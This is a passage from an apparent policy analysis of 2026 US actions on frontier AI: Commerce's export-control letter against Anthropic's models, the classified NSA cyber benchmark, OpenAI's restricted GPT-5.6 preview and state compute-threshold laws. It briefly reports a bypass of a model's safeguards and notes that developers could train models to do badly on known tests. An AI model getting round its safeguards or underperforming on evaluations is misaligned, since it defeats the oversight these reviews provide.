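Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would hide their identity when signing up, so a ban limited to six countries would miss such people if Anthropic cannot tell its users apart. That is a fair argument for a broad temporary order on anonymous customers, but it does little to justify cutting off Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew.

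### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. When a person in Toronto uses Fable, they send a question and get an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June, so Anthropic could hardly have known in advance that it needed a license.

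In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. That inference is weak on its own, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce needs the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a prompt does not release controlled technology. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

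One of two possible replies from Commerce is that enough access to a model amounts to obtaining part of the technology, because an outsider can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copycat on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The essay answers that the law does not treat object code as a release merely because someone might reverse-engineer it. Distillation seems a more practical threat than that comparison suggests, but it would better justify limiting bulk queries than banning every foreign user.

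*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the other reply, that a sufficiently dangerous answer might itself be an export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. This theory avoids the argument about release, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to the two models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" three days after the letter, before Bloomberg had published its text. Now that the text is public, the authority looks reasonable for foreign employees who handle the weights and doubtful for ordinary users.

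### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the export control. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control as a last resort when it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said that the exchanges had damaged trust. If Sacks's account is right, Commerce sought voluntary action before issuing its order, which is how enforcement should go.

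In his testimony, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests frontier models. The center is experienced, with more than 40 evaluations by Rasser's count. But its leaders serve at the pleasure of the commerce secretary, who signed the letter.

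The argument for acting quickly has some merit. A public explanation of a hole in a model's safeguards can help attackers find it, and an official who thinks he has learned of a serious one cannot spend months writing a rule. Anthropic itself suspected that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks most of a model's dangerous abilities. Commerce could not have used a compute threshold or test score to learn when someone had found one.

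### The case against it

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic was judging its own product, but an outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, made a related point. She told the Wall Street Journal that the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, as the Cato Institute's article notes. Anthropic also warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, because every model has such weaknesses.

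Commerce published neither its evidence nor its reasons, so nobody outside the government can settle this dispute. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the letter might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, so the letter served as a substitute for the licensing authority that the order did not create. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

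A better procedure could have been nearly as quick. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order that lapses unless a written finding follows within 30 days. Under that procedure, Commerce could have restricted Fable by June 15 and would have owed Anthropic a written explanation by mid-July. The government would have carried the burden of proof throughout. Only days before the letter, Amodei had similarly proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

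### Were Anthropic's rivals in the same position?

The Cato Institute's article applies the principle that the law should treat like cases alike. If Commerce controlled Fable and Mythos because of their advanced hacking ability, it should have been writing to other laboratories too. Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to do so. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard.

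The answer depends on what Commerce was worried about. If it was the flaws Fable found, GPT-5.5 raised the same concern or a greater one, since by Anthropic's account GPT-5.5 could find them without a bypass. But Commerce may have been worried about what a better bypass would unlock. Fable has Mythos's abilities behind a layer of safeguards, and Rasser, writing in late July, described other American developers as "close to" Mythos 5's level, which implies they had not reached it in June. On this view, a failure of Anthropic's safeguards would have unlocked stronger abilities than a failure of another developer's, and a letter to Anthropic alone was defensible.

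Kessler's phrase about the risks of spreading "the model" fits the second explanation better, but it is thin evidence. A one-page public statement of the capability that concerned Commerce would have let anyone check which explanation was right. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal method, in which BIS could publish technical parameters in a holding category it already keeps for newly controlled items. The parameters would then apply to any developer whose model met them.

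Late in June the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. By the end of the month officials were restricting both developers, but they had made a request to OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. Officials might say that Anthropic had already refused a request, which would be a sensible reason to escalate if true. The congressional letter asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before acting.

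Some people suspected the letter was revenge, given the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by writing that later events had vindicated his decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But Hegseth does not run Commerce, and an official who wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have restored both models within three weeks. No public document ties the June letter to the company's speech the way Michael's memo tied the Pentagon's label to it. Retaliation would have been much harder to prove than in the Pentagon case.

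### What Anthropic agreed to

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Four days later the terms were wider, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

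These are reasonable things to ask of a frontier developer, but neither provision Lutnick cited requires them. They bind only the company that accepted them, which did so while its best products were off the market. A rival has the same duties only if it has made a similar agreement.

The bargain may also strengthen Commerce's position in any future dispute. The June dispute was about whether Commerce could regulate access to a model at all, but the next may be about whether Anthropic looked for risks "proactively" enough, which Commerce is better placed to win. If Anthropic alleged that a new order was retaliation, officials could also point to any missed commitment as an innocent explanation.

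Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's label but did not sue over the letter, probably because bargaining looked like the better option. Bargaining took 18 days, about as long as Anthropic had waited for its first injunction against the Pentagon, and carried no risk of losing in court.

### Court review and the Legion LegalTech suit

A lawsuit would also have been harder to win. The exemption in section 4821 covers the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review as well as its rules on public comment. A company therefore cannot ask a judge to set aside an export-control letter as arbitrary and capricious, one of the four grounds on which Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California. It can generally bring only constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded its legal powers. A paper in a National Academies volume criticized a similar bar in the earlier export law and argued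 that judges could review more of Commerce's decisions without endangering national security.

The only challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asked the judge to vacate the directive, and said it would seek an order to stop enforcement in the meantime. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and it called the harm to its business "existential".

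Legion argued that the directive went beyond every statute that could support it. It invoked the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials and the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. That doctrine had been central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, so the argument was serious.

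Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that, so Commerce can still claim the power. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with voluntary testing, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

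## The classified test for covered frontier models

On June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to give the government a regular way to examine such models before release. The order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability under the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and invites developers to submit any model that reaches an undisclosed score. Participation is voluntary, but within a month OpenAI was limiting its newest model to about 20 customers at the government's request.

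### What section 3 provides

Section 3(a) of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting White House advisers and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that the order has no other definition of a covered model.

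Read strictly, "such a determination" means setting the threshold, and the order never names the official who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as having the NSA director both set the threshold and apply it, and objects that nobody outside could then catch his errors. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA is a practical choice because it knows a great deal about hacking. But its director answers to the secretary of war, who in June was Hegseth, and Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier.

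Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is partly meant to let operators of services such as power grids and banks use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

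The 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so they don't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the order also doesn't define when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end.

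A developer cannot refuse the "covered frontier model" label, even if it refuses to give the NSA access. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that the NSA decides which models are covered "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Koopman's point is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. To test an unreleased model, it needs the developer's help.

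Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The administration gave up little by including this clause because, as Just Security explains, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The clause also applies only to section 3. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce did not breach the order when it sent Anthropic an export-control letter ten days later.

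Under Section 5(c), a clause presidents routinely include in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit. It could still bring a constitutional claim such as retaliation, though it would be challenging a request it had agreed to.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The agencies had until August 1 to produce the test and the framework, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.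 A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber".

That is even-handed in principle, since it puts OpenAI under the same rule as Anthropic. But no one had published the rule or defined "Mythos-like".

OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, the company objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. That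 would let officials choose the customers rather than just be told who they are. OpenAI did not name the customers, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put their number at roughly 20.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer the Center's questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

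A White House official rejected that account, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." Yet OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light from government leadership, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

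He did not say what the many changes were, so a rival cannot learn from the episode what would satisfy officials. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic because its model was safer, because it had been showing officials the model since before the export letter, or because officials liked the company better. The first two would be proper reasons. None of these reports mentions the NSA director, the only official the order gives a decision to make.

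### The framework nobody published

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials went through the final version with invited companies.

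Outsiders know about the test through people briefed on those meetings. These people told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The last two terms are not clearly defined, and "national security risks" is broader than the cyber capabilities mentioned in section 3. The classified threshold may be more precise, but developers without access to it have only this loose wording to guide them.

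Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. That might make it harder for one hostile official to punish a company, but it also leaves a company with nobody in particular to appeal to.

The government should explain publicly why it exempts open models, which anyone can download. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts these models once they are released, which is sensible because nobody can recall a downloaded file. But that also makes a check before release more useful for an open model than for a closed one. Officials may have wanted to protect American open developers from a burden their Chinese competitors do not carry, which would be a respectable policy. Even so, if an open model and a closed model have the same hacking score, the government asks to see only the closed one. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding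 AI Framework to Open Models*, the day after the meeting, that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

Some in the industry feared that companies left off the invitation list would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about, according to Semafor. A voluntary scheme catches a dangerous model only if its developer takes part. On September 9, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

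### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

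On December 3 the White House AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the goals in what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

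The accord leaves less room for selective enforcement than the June requests did, because its deadlines are public and the same for all six companies, so anyone can see who misses them. Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors before the standards exist. The accord has no penalties, but an official who wanted an excuse to use some other power against a signatory could still cite a missed deadline, and he would not have to cite the same lapse by a company he likes.

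### Is it licensing?

Critics on the left and the right call the result "de facto licensing". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had created involuntary preapproval, and that events had confirmed this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

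The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the longest case that the administration's actions add up to licensing. The liberal think tank concedes that no single step does, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later, and the press then reported a government clearance. After that, it argues, a request from the White House carried an implied threat.

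The official answer is that the order forbids mandatory licensing, requires no company to submit anything, and sets no penalty for releasing a covered model. These claims are true. The Congressional Research Service lists as a weakness of the scheme that major developers may decline to take part, a concern that would make little sense under a real licensing system.

A license requirement makes a company wait for an official decision and punishes it for not waiting. The GPT-5.6 launch met the first condition in practice, since OpenAI held the model back from the public until officials were satisfied. There is less evidence for the second. The Cato Institute infers from the Fable shutdown that companies refusing the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had not refused the tests. By Cato's own account, it worked with officials to test the model and received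 assurances, and Commerce restricted the model anyway. The shutdown is better evidence that taking part offers no protection. There is no known case of a developer ignoring a request under the order, so we can only guess how officials would respond.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes OpenAI's experience in June and July but overstates the legal position. Cato argues that informal licensing is worse than formal licensing. A drug company seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration at least has technical criteria, reasons for the decision and a right to appeal. A developer in OpenAI's position had none of these, although unlike the drug company it was free to refuse, with uncertain consequences.

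The Center for American Progress worries most about how trusted partners are chosen. It imagines an administration secretly giving the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding them from the Democratic National Committee. Nothing like that has come to light, but it is possible because the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and nobody has to publish the list. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations had access in early August. A few weeks' head start with the best hacking model on the market is commercially valuable to a security company.

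### Where discretion hides in a test

An evaluation-based trigger measures what officials are worried about, so it can catch small but capable models that fall below a compute threshold. The drawback is that a model's score depends on the tasks, tools and settings used in the test, and someone has to choose them.

The choice of tasks could determine which models the test covers. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a full working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". A test that rewards finding flaws might therefore cover Sol, while one that requires complete attacks might not, though both would be reasonable tests of "advanced cyber capabilities".

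Test settings also affect the results. On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that researchers at UC Berkeley built with OpenAI and other laboratories, all three GPT-5.6 models improved substantially as OpenAI let them reason for longer. On another, ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. A tester who set a tight cap on text would probably rank Sol higher, while one who set no cap would find the two models similar.

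Even the speed of the server can affect a model's score. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which has time limits of two and six hours, on a faster version of its service than the public one. When it converted the times to public speeds, some runs exceeded the limit, so the same weights could have scored lower on the public service.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A model like Fable might refuse most of the tasks with its safeguards on and look harmless. Testing with safeguards off is more cautious because it measures what an attacker would get after a successful bypass. But a tester who left safeguards on for one company's model and turned them off for another's could change which one ranks as more dangerous without altering any results.

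In a close case, the pass mark and the number of runs can by themselves determine whether a model is covered. Suppose the secret test has 100 independent tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. Birch's model has a true success rate of 48 percent, so it would average 48 over many runs, just below the pass mark. The score on any one run varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 5 tasks, so the model reaches 50 in about 38 percent of runs.

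If officials run the test three times and count the best result, Birch goes uncovered only when all three runs fall short. The probability of that is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 24 percent, so the model is covered about 76 percent of the time. Other ways of counting the same three runs give very different probabilities of coverage, for both Birch and a stronger model that ought to be covered.

| How officials count | Chance of covering a 48% model | Chance of covering a 55% model |
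|---|---|---|
| One run | 38% | 87% |
| Best of three runs | 76% | over 99% |
| Average of three runs | 26% | 96% |
| All three runs must reach 50 | 6% | 65% |

Each of these methods has merit. Counting the best run makes sense if the concern is a determined attacker, who will also try more than once. Averaging gives the most accurate estimate. Requiring all three protects developers from bad luck but misses the stronger model about a third of the time. An official who is allowed to choose the method after seeing the scores can cover Alder and exempt Birch without falsifying anything.

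The number of attempts at each task has an even larger effect. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving any task on one try will score about 20. If it gets five independent tries and needs only one success, its chance on each task rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, which puts its score well above the threshold. Real models gain less than this because they can't solve some tasks no matter how often they try. For the same reason, scores from repeated runs on one fixed set of tasks vary less than the table implies, though the variation returns when testers switch to new tasks.

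### Secrecy and notice

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, or train safeguards that block those tasks and little else. A set of realistic hacking problems with solutions would also be useful to hackers, and an enemy might learn from the tests which kinds of attack the NSA fears.

The reasons for classifying the test questions apply much less to the score that counts as dangerous, the number of attempts or the list of tools, and hardly at all to the fact that the government has reviewed a model. De Mooy draws a comparison with the old export rules on encryption. The government published the key lengths that needed a license but kept its code-breaking methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning secrets.

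A secret pass mark also creates a danger that secret questions do not. An official who already knows that Alder's model scored 61 and Birch's scored 57 can set the mark at 60 so that only Alder's passes. Publishing the mark before the test prevents this.

Classified scores also make it nearly impossible for a developer to identify similar developers who were treated differently, as a selective-enforcement claim usually requires. According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. Those assessments were among the few places where an outsider could have compared different developers' results.

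### Middle ways

De Mooy would publish an evolving threshold of computing power or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review, but keep the hacking tests used in that review classified. Officials would need authority to update the threshold and to review models that fall below it, which brings back some discretion. If they had to give a written reason for each review of a model below the threshold, there would at least be a record of how often they did this.

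Before testing any model, the NSA could write down the tools, the time limits, the number of attempts, whether safeguards stay on and how it combines runs, and lodge a sealed copy with an inspector general. The protocol could stay secret, but a developer who suspected that officials had changed the method for its model could ask someone with a clearance to check. Officials could also treat scores near the threshold as undecided and retest with new tasks. Using 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would lower the chance that a model with a true success rate of 48 percent reaches the threshold in a single run from 38 percent to about 11 percent, but writing that many good secret hacking problems would be expensive.

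De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. To hold it longer, officials would have to name a legal power and state their grounds. This would stop them from blocking a release by never finishing the review. A slow or understaffed agency could let a dangerous model out by missing the deadline, but naming a legal power takes little time if the danger is clear. Developers would also get a written explanation, with secret parts removed, and an appeal to a different authority.

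The Federation of American Scientists wants assessors outside the NSA to evaluate models under the classified standard. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to do this, and the agencies would keep the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and expert staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

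The centers would be independent of the developers but would depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them, spent 2026 in court against Anthropic. A scorer worried about losing next year's contract may not feel free to report that a disliked company's model scored below the threshold. Pressure on either center would be easier to detect if two centers scored each model separately and both results went to the inspector general before the NSA director saw them.

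## State laws with compute and revenue thresholds

The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, and officials can change it. California, New York and Illinois instead set their thresholds in public statutes. Each state regulates developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserves most of the duties for those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An official's opinion of a company doesn't affect either threshold. However, some of the best models now fall below the compute threshold.

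### Three nearly identical laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July.

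| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Compute line | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
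| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the numbers | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office | Legislature, with yearly advice from the emergency management agency |

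The figure for California's maximum fine comes from BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the yearly advice to the California Legislature. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois dates and fines.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, and may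 not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has far fewer duties than one that exceeds both. It must report incidents, avoid misleading statements, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state requirement of its kind. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The engrossed Illinois bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the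 next year.

### What the numbers take away from officials

Under these laws, officials in Sacramento cannot declare Alder a frontier developer because they disliked a speech by its chief executive, and they cannot quietly exempt Birch. Alder can tell whether it is covered before it starts training, because the California and New York definitions include developers that intend to exceed the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* contrasts this approach with the federal executive order of June 2026, which gave no compute figure.

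The state laws also give officials no power to approve, delay or suspend a model. Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to decide for themselves. New York and Illinois come closest to a license, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. But the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and neither law expressly lets officials reject one. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Both states must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which is an easy and fairly good check on favoritism because every competitor can see if a name is missing.

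Small fines limit the damage an abusive official could do, but they also make the laws a weak deterrent. A first violation would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, and a later one in New York or Illinois at most 0.6 percent. Publicity from a lawsuit could cost a developer more than the fine.

### What the numbers leave open

None of the numbers in these laws helps anyone decide whether a safety framework is good enough. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, because a framework there describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's describes how the developer "approaches" it. An attorney general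 could decide that Birch's two paragraphs on cybersecurity lack detail, or that they are sufficient.

Developers also have an incentive to promise little, because breaking their own frameworks is a violation. Suppose Alder promises an outside test of every model before release, while Birch promises outside tests "where appropriate". Both skip a test. Alder has probably broken the law and Birch probably has not, so an attorney general could justify suing only Alder.

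The laws also set numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, which they define as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. These thresholds give limited certainty because a developer has to estimate the harm before any incident, and an attorney general can later argue that it estimated badly.

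An exception covers information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Had it applied to the June dispute over Fable, it would have helped Anthropic to the extent that the software flaws Fable found were already publicly documented. Anthropic's other argument, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, would not have counted because GPT-5.5 is a foundation model.

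The attorney general then chooses which violations to pursue. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states. The New York and Illinois laws rule out private lawsuits, so nobody else there can act if the attorney general leaves a company alone. Outsiders can compare the companies' published frameworks and transparency reports, which gives a developer some of the comparator evidence that claimants under *Armstrong* usually lack. But all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so if Alder and Birch both report an incident late and only Alder is fined, Alder may never learn that Birch was late too.

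The ban on misleading statements poses a particular risk to outspoken companies, because a chief executive who talks about catastrophic risk every week gives an attorney general more statements to challenge than one who never mentions it. The laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could raise a First Amendment defense, but it would still have to pay to defend the lawsuit.

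State officials can also pass what they learn to officials with stronger powers. New York's office may send incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and Illinois officials may send them to the federal government. A report that exposes a developer to a modest state fine could end up supporting a federal export-control letter. Sometimes that would be the right result, but neither text requires officials to tell the developer that they have shared the report.

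### Counting the operations

Suppose Alder trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The original run alone is 20 percent below the 10^26 threshold, but the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 is 10 percent above it. All three laws, in nearly identical words, count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so they cover Alder.

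Birch reaches the same test scores with 4 × 10^25 operations in total and falls outside the rule under either method. The different treatment of the companies comes from the rule itself and no official chose it, so this is a poor match between the rule and the danger rather than selective enforcement.

Even the clearer wording leaves some questions open. For example, the definitions do not mention synthetic data. Suppose Birch also spent 7 × 10^25 operations running another model to write its training data. Counting those would bring Birch to 1.1 × 10^26 as well. New York's office may adopt rules to implement the act, so it could answer the question in advance. In California and Illinois, the question might first come up in a lawsuit, when the attorney general already knows which company each answer would hurt.

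The word "operation" is also loose, because the laws count integer and floating-point operations without specifying their numerical precision. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, puts the ratio at about 2 on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 on the new Rubin chips. A set of Rubin chips that performs 6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit numbers could therefore perform about 2.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit numbers in the same time. Depending on the precision the developer uses, the same chips running for the same number of days could end up under the threshold or well over it.

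### Self-reporting and ways around the line

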